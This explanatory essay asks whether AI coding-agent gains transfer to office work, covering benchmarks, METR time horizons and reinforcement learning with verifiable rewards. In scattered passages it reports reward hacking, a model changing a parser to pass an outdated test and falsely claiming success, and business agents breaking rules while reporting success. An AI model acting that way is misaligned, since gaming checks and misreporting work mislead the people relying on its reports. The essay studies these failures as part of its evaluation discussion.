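# Whether Software-Engineering Gains in AI Agents Transfer to Other Domains

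## What the question asks and the terms it needs

AI agents are language models that pursue a goal over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. They have advanced fastest in software engineering, which is also where evaluators test them most. In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human engineer sixteen hours. Marcus discusses this result at length in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led a new test of office projects but fully solved 3 percent of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

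Researchers disagree about what such a contrast means. Some think progress in coding shows a general ability to act autonomously, which will appear in office work after a delay. Others think coding is a special case because models have abundant code to learn from and the work is easy to grade automatically. Before either result, METR, the Berkeley non-profit whose tests produced the sixteen-hour figure, noted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that models could not reliably handle even remote executive assistance, although their capabilities were clearly rising fast. Part of the gap between the two 2026 figures may also come from how they were measured, since one describes self-contained tasks with automatic checks and the other counts only deliverables that met every criterion on a list.

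### Agents, harnesses and benchmarks

A language model by itself only produces text. To make it act, developers put it inside a harness (many papers say "scaffold"), software that gives the model tools and a memory and runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, and the harness executes it and returns the output, until the model marks the task as finished or uses up its budget. A coding agent's main tools are a command line and a file editor, so it acts by writing and running code. In computer use, the agent views screenshots and uses a mouse and keyboard to operate ordinary programs through their graphical interfaces. The same model can work in either way, depending on the harness.

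A score therefore measures a model and a harness together. When METR moved its tests to a new software framework in January 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks in both frameworks. Two, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in the old one. The length of task that o3 could manage fell from 94 minutes in the old framework to 78 in the new one.

An agent benchmark is a collection of tasks, each with an instruction, a starting state, and a script that checks the result. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes these parts in OSWorld, a widely used test of computer use. The instruction is in plain language, the starting state is a saved copy of a desktop with certain files and windows open, and the script inspects the desktop afterwards and returns a score. In a coding benchmark, the starting state is typically a code repository with a fault in it, and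 the script is a suite of tests that the repaired program must pass. Evaluators run the agent on each task several times, because the outcome varies from run to run. They also look for reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the checker without doing the task.

No test suite exists for a strategy memo, so office benchmarks mostly rely on a rubric, a list of criteria by which a person or another model grades the work, or on pairwise comparison, in which a judge sees two submissions and picks the better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, the office test on which Claude Fable 5 scored 3 percent, combines the two. Pairwise comparisons yield an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. An Elo rating ranks models against one another, so a rising rating doesn't show whether a client would accept the memo.

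### Full completion and partial score

Evaluators can score tasks with many criteria in two ways. Full completion is the share of tasks in which the agent meets every criterion, and the partial score is the average share of criteria it meets. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and the agent meets each one with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the rest. Its expected partial score is 95 percent, but its chance of meeting all 20 criteria is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 percent. If the agent improves to 98.5 percent per criterion, that chance rises to about 74 percent, so a gain of 3.5 points in the partial score roughly doubles the rate of full completion.

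Assuming that criteria fail independently is a simplification, since an agent that misreads its brief will fail many of them at once. A partial score of 95 percent is compatible with full completion anywhere between 95 percent (one task in twenty fails every criterion and the others are perfect) and zero (every task has exactly one flaw). Failures do cluster somewhat in real results. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 53.3 percent partial and 21.2 percent full completion for its largest model on OSWorld 2.0, a newer test of long desktop workflows. If each workflow had only five equal and independent checkpoints, full completion would be about 4 percent. The model apparently completes some workflows and makes much less progress on others.

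Announcements mix these conventions. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it claimed a lead of 5.5 percentage points over Claude Fable 5.2 on the partial-credit measure of Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work. It also claimed more than twice Fable's pass rate on a legal benchmark where a single material error reduces a submission's score to zero. Improvements of the same underlying size could produce both the small lead on the first test and the large one on the second. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports both claims and gives a figure based on an even stricter standard, the 62.5 percent of a set of spreadsheet questions that Astra answered correctly on all five attempts. Coding benchmarks usually require full completion, counting a task as failed if one required test fails, so it is fairer to compare their results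 with full-completion rates on office work than with partial-credit scores.

### Training and the length of tasks

Developers build a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in a vast body of writing that includes much public code. Post-training uses either worked examples or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a reward signal scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. A verifiable reward is one that a program computes without human or model judgment, for instance by running a test suite. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the gain in coding and mathematics because programs can check the answers there, and it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains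 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. Researchers call a task "in distribution" when it resembles what the model trained on, and a high score on such tasks may be weak evidence of how the model performs on others.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, introduced the best-known measure of progress in agents, the 50% time horizon. This is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%. To estimate it, METR times professionals on a set of tasks and has the agent attempt the same ones. The tasks range from picking out the shell script among four file names (three seconds) to speeding up a financial simulation with custom graphics-chip code (eight hours). A task between these extremes is writing a program that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes).

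The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent runs, which is usually much less than the time a human needs. The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the agent's chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also depends on the success rate chosen. Claude Mythos Preview's falls from sixteen hours at 50 percent to about four at 80 percent (Naam, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). Estimates at the top of the range are also very noisy. METR's estimate of twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

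METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the tasks in its suite as primarily software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a program can evaluate. The January 2026 version of the suite has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR says a two-hour horizon does not mean that an AI can do any intellectual task a person could do in two hours, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

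The suite is narrow in its working conditions as well as its subject matter. *Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real ones. The agent never has to coordinate or compete with anyone, it seldom has to conserve a limited resource, and its mistakes have minor consequences. Steady improvement on hard technical tasks is still some evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost none. But programmers also have colleagues and budgets, so the suite leaves out part of software work as well as all of office work.

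METR has begun to widen its range of tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the new horizon at about a working week. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in one of the open-ended tasks, and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

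### Three senses of transfer

People who ask whether coding gains "transfer" may have any of three claims in mind, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

Training transfer means that training in one domain raises performance in another. For example, a model trained by reinforcement learning to repair faulty programs might also become better at reconciling accounts, even though it had no training on accounting tasks. Establishing this requires an experiment, ideally one that compares two copies of the same model that differ only in the coding training.

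Predictive transfer means that, across models, scores in one domain predict scores in another, whatever the cause. For example, the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to a doubling of METR's time horizon at 80 percent success. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports that a method called PACE predicts agents' scores from cheap tests that don't involve an agent. Statisticians would look for a general factor in such scores, meaning a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many benchmarks.

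Instrumental transfer means that an agent uses its coding skill to do a task that is not about software. For example, an agent asked to summarise spending across several hundred files writes a script that opens them, adds up the figures and draws a chart. Some office benchmarks provide tools that suit this approach. Artificial Analysis gives models a command line and a web browser in its version of GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations.

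Any of these can hold while another fails. Suppose that every large developer buys separate training material for code, law and spreadsheets, and that the richest buy the most of each. Coding scores will then predict legal scores very well, even if coding practice never improved any model's legal work. Conversely, coding practice might improve every model's office work by the same amount while developers differ widely in how much office material they add. Training transfer would then be real, but the coding ranking would predict the office ranking poorly. A model that judges contracts no better than before may still find the relevant clause sooner, because it can search ten thousand files with a script. It loses that advantage in a program that offers only windows and buttons, regardless of how scores correlate.

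A forecast can also rank models correctly without predicting how well they perform. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, though those two could still be the best of the six.

Forecasts can fail within software as well. Naam calculates that, at 80 percent success, the task lengths people extrapolate from the capabilities index are 33 times what OpenAI's agents manage on real research tasks inside the company, and 41 times the figure at Google. Some of this gap depends on whose working time is used to measure the tasks, since Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues. Success also varies with the kind of work. In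 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeed on 79 percent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and on 25 percent of those that involve writing code for the systems that serve models. Naam's comparison is serious evidence that benchmarks overstate what agents do at work, but it does not directly test whether coding skill carries over to fields such as law or accounting. It compares task lengths based on METR's software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks with those for research tasks inside AI companies, and both sets of tasks are largely technical computer work.

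Risk assessors need to know which kinds of transfer hold because most measurements of autonomy come from software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, as METR says of its own suite. Kwa and colleagues note that many developers have committed to choosing safeguards based on measured capabilities, with dangers such as the autonomous development of biological or nuclear weapons in mind. Software tests are directly relevant to cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For dangers that also require laboratory work or managing people, the tests are informative only to the extent that the skills transfer, and an assessor who misjudges this will either raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. Public debate often skips the question of transfer. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes enthusiasts who see general intelligence in METR's chart, worriers who see catastrophe,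 and chief executives who see the end of whole departments. In November 2026, a new wave of alarm followed a METR report that AI development at Anthropic was running roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) observes that this estimate also rests on scores on well-specified tests.

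## The view that coding progress reflects general ability

People who hold this view think coding agents are already general agents and that their name is misleading. In October 2025, Barry Zhang of Anthropic wrote that a prototype of his had shown Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to be "a general-purpose agent" (quoted in Willison 2025). Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI told LinearB that Codex, the rival product, is "fairly general". People who hold this view disagree about how general these agents are. Dean Ball writes in Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents* that coding agents now meet some definitions of artificial general intelligence. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *Claude Code is about so much more than coding*, says Claude Code falls short of that and compares it to a smart person on their first day at work.

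Three arguments support the view, each using a different sense of transfer. If long tasks make the same demands in every field, practice on code should improve other work (training transfer). If office work happens in software, an agent can do it by writing code (instrumental transfer). If models that improve on code also improve on nearly everything else, coding scores indicate general progress (predictive transfer).

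### Long tasks make the same demands in every field

Anthropic's *Building agents with the Claude Agent SDK* describes the loop in which Claude Code works: it gathers context, acts, verifies the result and repeats. In September 2025 the company renamed the developer kit behind Claude Code from the Claude Code SDK to the Claude Agent SDK, because the same loop could run other kinds of agents. The article's example is an email agent that searches past conversations, writes code to read attachments, and checks that an address is valid before sending. In *Coding Agents Are the Foundation for Every Agent You'll Ever Build*, Partee (2026) says he thinks swapping the compiler for a customer database turns a coding agent into a sales agent.

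These examples show that a harness can move between fields. Whether a model's skill moves with it is a separate matter, and the argument for that has three premises:

1. Long tasks in every field require an agent to choose subgoals, keep track of the situation, hold to constraints and check results.
2. Models have improved at coding largely because they have become better at these things, and only partly because they know more about code.
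3. A model that learns to do these things in code also does them elsewhere.

If all three hold, progress in coding should carry over to any long task the model has the knowledge to attempt. Training on either office work or software should then make the same kinds of error rarer in both. If coding is instead a special case, training should mostly improve the field it covers. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) report one result of the kind the argument predicts, a gain of 5.8 points on a coding benchmark after training on office tasks alone.

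### Goal-directed execution

Ritchie and colleagues, who work at the data company Surge AI, also give the clearest statement of what might transfer. They call it goal-directed execution, the ability to keep goals and a picture of the situation coherent across nested tasks. Its basic unit is a loop. The agent has a goal, which is a desired state of the environment (including what the agent knows about it), and a working state, which is its current, possibly mistaken picture of the environment. It compares the two, acts, observes the result and updates the picture, repeating until the picture satisfies the goal.

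An action too abstract to carry out becomes a goal with its own loops. An agent that has to review a company's software subscriptions must find the contracts, set the criteria for keeping a product, extract renewal dates and collect usage data. Collecting usage data splits further, because each product has its own dashboard. Ritchie and colleagues mapped one successful office run of only 42 tool calls in this way and counted 53 loops, nested up to ten levels deep. The idea resembles a model of human planning that the psychologist George Miller and his co-authors published in 1960. The loops describe the agent's behaviour, without assuming that a language model stores a literal list of goals.

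The account divides the ability into four parts. The examples below come from pairs of runs on the same task, in which a model failed before the office training and succeeded after it.

**Goal formation** means turning the larger objective into the right immediate target. One office task was to measure how often clicks on a homepage led to views of a store. The original model divided clicks by store views, got conversion rates above 100 percent, and continued despite noting that this was strange. The software task was to make database functions in the forum program NodeBB return only selected fields. The model found helper functions that already did this, but wrote its own version and changed how the program treated missing objects.

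**State construction** means finding the relevant information and combining it into a usable picture. In a market-research task, the original model discarded spreadsheet cells containing formulas as non-numeric, although the report depended on their values. The trained model reopened the workbook to read the calculated figures. The matching software task was to make Ansible, an automation tool, reject names that contain reserved Python keywords. The original model read the relevant code, then added a check that called a function under a name the file did not define, and 19 tests failed. The trained model used the repository's existing validator.

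An agent has **goal stability** if it keeps to a higher-level requirement while struggling with a local problem. The original model had to build a timetable of second-year courses, and it correctly ruled out a first-year statistics course. Later, while repairing an overloaded semester, it put that course back in and claimed that every course met the rule. It made a similar mistake with a parser that had to preserve line-break characters. Its first version was correct, but the model then changed it to pass an outdated test that required stripping a trailing line break.

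Verification means working out what evidence would show that the goal has been reached, and then getting that evidence. In a library task, the original model read part of a spreadsheet, listed 44 history books and inspected the list, but never checked whether it had read the whole catalogue. The trained model compared two views of the data and confirmed that both contained the same 347 history authors. In the chat program Element, the original model reorganised a component and confirmed that the component's new functions were available, but did not look for code that still called the functions it had removed.

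In most of these pairs, the office mistake resembles the software mistake, so it is plausible that one ability lies behind both. But Ritchie and colleagues developed the four categories by reading these runs, and they chose the clearest cases to present. The categories are also broad enough to fit almost any error. The model that inverted the conversion rate may have formed a bad goal, or it may not have known what a conversion rate is. The researchers acknowledge that greater persistence or better instruction-following could explain part of the improvement.

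If staying on track is a general ability, and frontier models can stay on track through software tasks that take a person many hours, then something else must explain why Claude Fable 5 scored 3 percent on office projects. Possible explanations include stricter grading and the model's ignorance of what a client expects.

### Whether shared demands mean shared learning

The argument's weakest premise is that a model that learns these things in code also does them elsewhere. An electrician and a proofreader both have to check their work, but neither becomes much better at the other's job by practising their own. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. A model trained on code might learn to work out how to check that a job is done, or it might only learn to run the test suite before finishing. These two habits look identical in a repository with good tests, but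 they lead to different behaviour on work without tests, such as a strategy memo.

Coding progress may instead reflect a narrower habit. Haldar, in *Coding Agents Are Outliers*, points out that models know to run tests after writing code because their training data documents programmers' whole working process. Few public texts describe daily work in materials science or drug discovery. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, suspect that training on code can even do harm. Faulty code produces an error message, but a bad business decision usually doesn't, so an agent may learn to treat a task as complete once its script runs.

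In defense of this view, Ritchie and colleagues suggest that post-training mainly makes a model more reliable at using knowledge it already has from pre-training. If so, the training tasks would not need to teach the facts of each new field. This is plausible for spreadsheets and contracts, which the public web covers well, but much less so for the poorly documented fields that Haldar has in mind.

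The other reply is that models generalise when their training is broad enough. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's chief executive compared reinforcement learning to the early history of pre-training. He recalled that GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of fiction and generalised poorly to other text, and that generalisation came with GPT-2, which was trained on a wide sample of the internet. He thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path, from mathematics contests to code and now to many other tasks, and he said Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't".

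Amodei gave no measurements for that claim in the interview. GPT-1, his analogy, improved on one kind of text without improving much on others, which supports training on many kinds of task but gives little reason to expect much from code alone. Patel asked why developers pay for training environments that teach particular programs, such as Slack, if models can learn on the fly. Amodei answered only for Anthropic, which he said wants a wide range of training tasks, as in pre-training, and is not trying to teach every skill. That answer is coherent, but it makes the claim hard to check from outside, because an observer who sees a model improve at spreadsheets cannot tell whether it generalised from code or was trained on spreadsheets.

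Amodei puts 90 percent on AI reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Part of his remaining doubt concerns work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* replies that more work is verifiable than it seems, because many large tasks break down into parts that someone can check.

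Models seem able to learn planning without much help from human designers. Ethan Mollick, who researches management, had expected that people would need to design how groups of agents divide their work, much as they design a company. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (One Useful Thing, 2026), he writes that he was wrong and that AI can learn to organise work too. However, he does not trace this skill to training on code.

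### Office work happens in software

The second argument does not depend on a model learning anything general. Hashim replaces the question of whether something is a coding task with "can this be done digitally?" Most office work happens through software, and an agent that can write and run code can operate most software. If operating the software is also most of what the work requires, agents that get better at coding will also get better at office work.

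Hashim, who says he cannot code, had Claude Code draft his tax filing from bank statements and invoices, book theatre tickets around his calendar, and build automations that he expects to save his team half a day a week. Alexander Embiricos, who leads the Codex product at OpenAI, thinks every agent will need to code because agents use computers best by writing code, according to *Why humans are AI's biggest bottleneck* in Lenny's Newsletter. Thariq Shihipar, who wrote Anthropic's post about the renamed kit, believes that most knowledge work can be turned into code. He gives the examples of keeping personal accounts with a Python script instead of Excel and editing video with a command-line tool, according to *绝大部分“知识工作”都可以变成代码*, a summary by the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻.

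If this argument is right, better coding should improve performance on office tasks even when a model's judgment about office work stays the same. The gains should be largest where a script can reach the files and data, and smallest where the agent has to click through windows. Someone who thinks coding is special because it is easy to grade would expect the gains to depend more on whether a program can check the result than on whether the agent can use a script.

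The weakest premise is that an agent that can operate a job's software can do most of the job. Patel employs video editors, who become valuable by spending months learning what he and his audience like. An agent can cut film with a command-line tool, but the tool provides no information about where to cut. Patel suspects that coding advanced quickly because a codebase contains most of what a newcomer needs to know, and he doubts that many other jobs have an equivalent. Amodei replied that an agent could study past interviews, the history of edits and the audience's comments, and could question the staff. But he also said this depends on general control of a computer screen, and that unreliable computer use was one of the things holding back deployment, so even on his account coding ability is not enough.

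A coding agent can run its code and correct it. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, Willison considers it an open question how many other fields suit this loop. Ivanov and colleagues tested agents in a company's business software, and their results give some reason for caution. The agents handled simple orders well but broke rules on complex ones while reporting success.

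### Models tend to improve on many things at once

The subtitle of Miessler's *Coding is a Meta-Task* states the third argument: "When models get better at coding, they get better at everything". On this view, models that improved at coding have also improved at nearly everything else, and the best explanation is a single underlying ability. Progress in coding would therefore be a sign of general progress.

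According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), a project that started with coding now serves as the basis for an agent that can help with computer work more broadly. The scores published with it only partly support the view that coding progress reflects general ability.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing issues in code repositories | 55.6 | 56.4 | 56.8 |
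| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command-line tasks | 62.2 | 64.0 | 77.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Computer use | 37.9 | 38.2 | 64.7 |
| GDPval (wins or ties) | Tasks from 44 occupations | 70.9 | not given | 70.9 |

GPT-5.3-Codex improved greatly on command-line tasks and on computer use, which fits this view. But its largest gain was in computer use, while its score on repository repairs rose by about one point and its score on office tasks did not change. If a single general ability had caused the gains, they would probably have been more even. OpenAI may have trained the model more heavily on computer use.

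Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, doubts that all abilities improve together. In Interconnects' *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress* (2025), he writes that the quality of chat and prose has levelled off while coding continues to improve. He still sees coding as the path to general agents, because writing and running code opens up a new way of working with a computer.

Even where scores rise together, inferring a single ability is the weakest step in the argument, because separate training in each field would produce the same pattern. Extra training on code alone should raise other scores if one ability is responsible, but not if developers are improving each field separately. Comparing GPT-5.2 with its coding version, GPT-5.2-Codex, comes fairly close to testing this. The coding version leads by 0.8 points on repository repairs, 1.8 on command-line tasks and 0.3 on computer use, but its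 coding advantage is too small to show whether a large one would carry over.

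## The view that coding is a special case, rich in data and easy to grade

People who take the opposite view think coding agents improved so fast because software has two advantages over most other work. Programmers have published an enormous record of how they work, and computers can check much of what they produce. These advantages would also explain why results on office work lag so far behind. On this view, agents may still become good at office work, but someone first has to collect the data and build the graders.

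In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job in the 1980s was whether a programmer could write it down as fixed steps, as with typing or bookkeeping. He argues that the best predictor now is whether a program can score the work, because a model can practise anything a program can score. For everything else, developers have to rely on imitation or on "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed". Karpathy therefore allows that practice on code might help with other kinds of work, but he wouldn't count on it.

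### The record that programmers leave

A public code repository contains a record of how the code was developed as well as the code itself. Its history shows every change, usually with a note on its purpose. Issues describe faults in the words of the people who ran into them, reviews record the objections of experienced colleagues, and tests specify what the program must do. A developer can turn a repaired fault into a training task by restoring the repository to its state just before the repair, giving the model the issue as its instruction, and using the tests that came with the repair to check the model's solution. Repositories therefore supply both text for pre-training and tasks for post-training.

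Other professions mostly publish results. Courts release judgments and many filings, but law firms keep their drafts, their partners' corrections and their advice to clients confidential. A company's annual report may mention that a manager closed a branch, but it won't list the options she turned down, and years may pass before anyone knows whether she was right. Designers show the finished page and discard the versions the client rejected. A model can learn what a contract or a web page looks like from such material, but much less about how someone produced it.

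The format of code also suits language models. Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that coding was the "perfect first thing" for them, because programmers work in text and had already built tools that agents can use. For example, when an agent changes a program, existing software shows a reviewer which lines differ. Karpathy knew of nothing similar for slides, which are arrangements of graphics.

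Patel doubted that this explanation was enough. He had struggled to get useful results from models on transcripts, which are also text, and his friend Andy Matuschak had tried worked examples, further training and retrieval without getting flashcards he was happy with. Karpathy admitted he didn't have a very good answer, though he thought code was more structured than prose. These are two people's experiences with 2025 models, but they are evidence that being text doesn't by itself explain why models do well at coding. Transcripts are also plentiful, but no test suite can tell a good edit from a bad one.

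Adding data can improve a single skill. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2026), Karpathy recalled that chess improved a lot between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many people took this for general progress, but he had read that OpenAI had added a huge amount of chess data. The story is second-hand, but if it is right, it shows how easily an observer can mistake the effect of added data for a gain in general ability.

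Training data for computer use is very scarce. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Patel points out that developers have no large collection of recordings of people operating software. He quotes Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, which compares the problem to trying to train GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980. Patel concedes that ordinary text may already teach a model a good deal about how interfaces work. GPT-5.3-Codex's large gain in computer use suggests that developers can overcome much of the shortage.

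The public record also can't explain why coding agents improved so much when they did, because programmers had already been publishing their work for many years. In Willison's account, the change came in November 2025, when GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 went from writing code that mostly worked to writing code that almost always did what he asked. He attributes the change to two companies putting all their effort into coding. Karpathy noticed a similar change that December. His review of the year, quoted in Willison (2025), describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the new major stage of training. That timing fits the argument from grading better than the argument from data.

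### Work that is easier to check than to do

The argument from grading relies on the asymmetry of verification, the idea that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and moments to check. A team of engineers may need years to build a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Other tasks are harder to check than to do, such as inventing a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a minute, while finding out whether it is good for people takes years.

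Code is not always easy to check. Wei notes that confirming that someone else's data-processing program works can take as long as writing it. But once someone has written test cases that cover the required behaviour, each later check takes almost no effort, just as an answer key lets a teacher mark a difficult mathematics paper in minutes.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He breaks verifiability into five properties, which the table applies to a software repair with a good test suite and to a strategy memo.

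| Property | Software repair with good tests | Strategy memo |
|---|---|---|
| People agree on what a good solution is | Largely, once they agree on the tests | Often not, even among experienced managers |
| A check takes seconds | Often seconds, sometimes minutes | An hour to read, perhaps years to see the outcome |
| Many checks can run at once | Yes, given enough computers | Only as many as there are qualified readers |
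| The check tracks quality closely | As closely as the tests cover the required behaviour | Loosely, since fluent writing can hide a bad plan |
| The check can rank solutions | Partly, by tests passed or running speed | Partly, by comparing memos in pairs |

Wei explains the law by arguing that a model learns most when training can make many informative updates. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the proportional relationship that the word "law" implies. His main evidence is that most proposed benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has since solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the record of solved benchmarks contains few hard-to-check tasks and can't show how much slower progress on those has been.

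### How a verifiable reward trains a model

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards repeats a short procedure across thousands of tasks. For a coding task, it runs as follows:

1. The developer chooses a repository with a known fault and holds back the tests that a correct repair must pass.
2. The model attempts the repair several times, say eight, each time in a fresh copy of the repository. The attempts differ because the model picks each fragment of text partly at random.
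3. The test suite runs on each result. An attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
4. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for the eight attempts.
5. It adjusts the model so that what it did in the above-average attempts becomes more probable and what it did in the others becomes less probable.

One common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, as Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rubric Dropout*. If two of the eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. Training therefore needs tasks that the model sometimes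 passes and sometimes fails.

Over the whole set of tasks, a standard form of this training tries to maximise the following quantity:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a task from the training set and y is one complete attempt at it. The model in training, π, assigns a probability to every possible attempt, and π₀ is the same model before this training began. The verifier's score for an attempt is r(x, y), and E[r(x, y)] is the average score over tasks and attempts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from π₀. It is the average, over the attempts that π makes, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for an attempt to π₀'s. It is zero if the two models behave identically. The coefficient β ≥ 0 sets how heavily drift counts against the score.

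Without the penalty, a model may start producing gibberish that exploits a flaw in the reward, as Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) explain in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*.

Nothing in the formula refers to code. A developer could use a lawyer's marks for r(x, y) and change nothing else, but the lawyer would have to mark an enormous number of attempts. In an invented example, training on 10,000 tasks with eight attempts at each needs 80,000 gradings. Grading would cost $800 at one cent per test run, but $8 million at $100 per expert review. If each review took an hour, the grading would occupy one expert for about 40 years. Neither sum includes the cost of running the model or writing the tasks.

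Code has further advantages for this kind of practice. Karpathy says a model must be able to start a new attempt whenever it needs to. A developer can restore a repository from a saved copy in seconds, but nobody can restart a negotiation as if the first round had never happened. Error messages also let the agent correct itself long before it receives a final score. Few of the people who train the models could tell a good audit from a poor one, but they are programmers, so they can use coding agents in their own work and see what goes wrong.

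Checks during the work matter more as tasks get longer. Patel observes that an agent may have to operate a computer for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job, so each score takes longer to get and makes it harder to tell which step went wrong. In a coding task of that length, a programmer can test each part along the way.

Labs also choose what models practise according to commercial interest. In the interview for Sequoia Capital, Karpathy attributed models' uneven abilities to a combination of whether a task is "verifiable" and whether "labs care". He suspects that many checkable tasks never enter training because the skill isn't useful enough. As a result, he said, a model could restructure a 100,000-line codebase but advised him to walk to a car wash 50 metres away, even though he wanted to wash his car.

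If ease of grading is what matters, agents should also perform unevenly within software, and Karpathy gives an example. An agent building an app for him matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address, although a customer may well use different addresses for the payment service and the account. Such code runs without errors, and a test suite catches the fault only if its author thought of a customer with two addresses.

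### Skills that an agent would have to learn on the job

Another argument against broad transfer from code is based on what AI developers spend money on. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that people don't rehearse every program they might need, so developers who pay to have their models practise a program such as Excel must expect them to generalise poorly. He wrote this before he questioned Amodei about environments that teach particular programs.

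That doesn't necessarily follow, because a developer might buy Excel practice as a cheap way to remove the last errors, even if practice on code had already taught the model much of what it needed. Patel considers a similar reply, that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately, and he accepts it for common tools such as browsers. But he thinks most jobs depend on skills particular to one company, which nobody will build an environment for. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher told her that a model could easily learn this. Patel answers that the model would need new training for the way each laboratory prepares its slides, and again for the next small task, whereas a human colleague would pick these up from a few remarks.

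Patel calls the missing ability continual learning, meaning improving through experience on the job. In his June 2025 essay, he compares using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. Coding agents have the same weakness. He found that after Claude Code condensed a long session into a summary, it would often undo an improvement because the summary left out the reason for it. But a coding agent can recover much of what it forgets by reading the repository.

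Patel estimated that if progress stopped, AI would displace less than a quarter of white-collar employment. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* replies that even models that never learned on the job would transform the economy, because people would rebuild their work around what the models can do. This reply concerns economic effects, so Patel could accept it and still hold that coding skill has not carried over to other domains.

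Anson Ho's *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025), written for Epoch AI, also gives missing context as part of the reason people still wrote their own emails. The best models then had a time horizon of about an hour, and most emails take less time than that. A good email often depends on an earlier conversation or on the sender's preferences, and a model may have access to neither. Ho also cites a calculation by Tamay Besiroglu to show how much a time horizon depends on the kind of task. By that calculation, a horizon based on chess would have reached hours or days in the early 1990s, though the result relies on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to task lengths.

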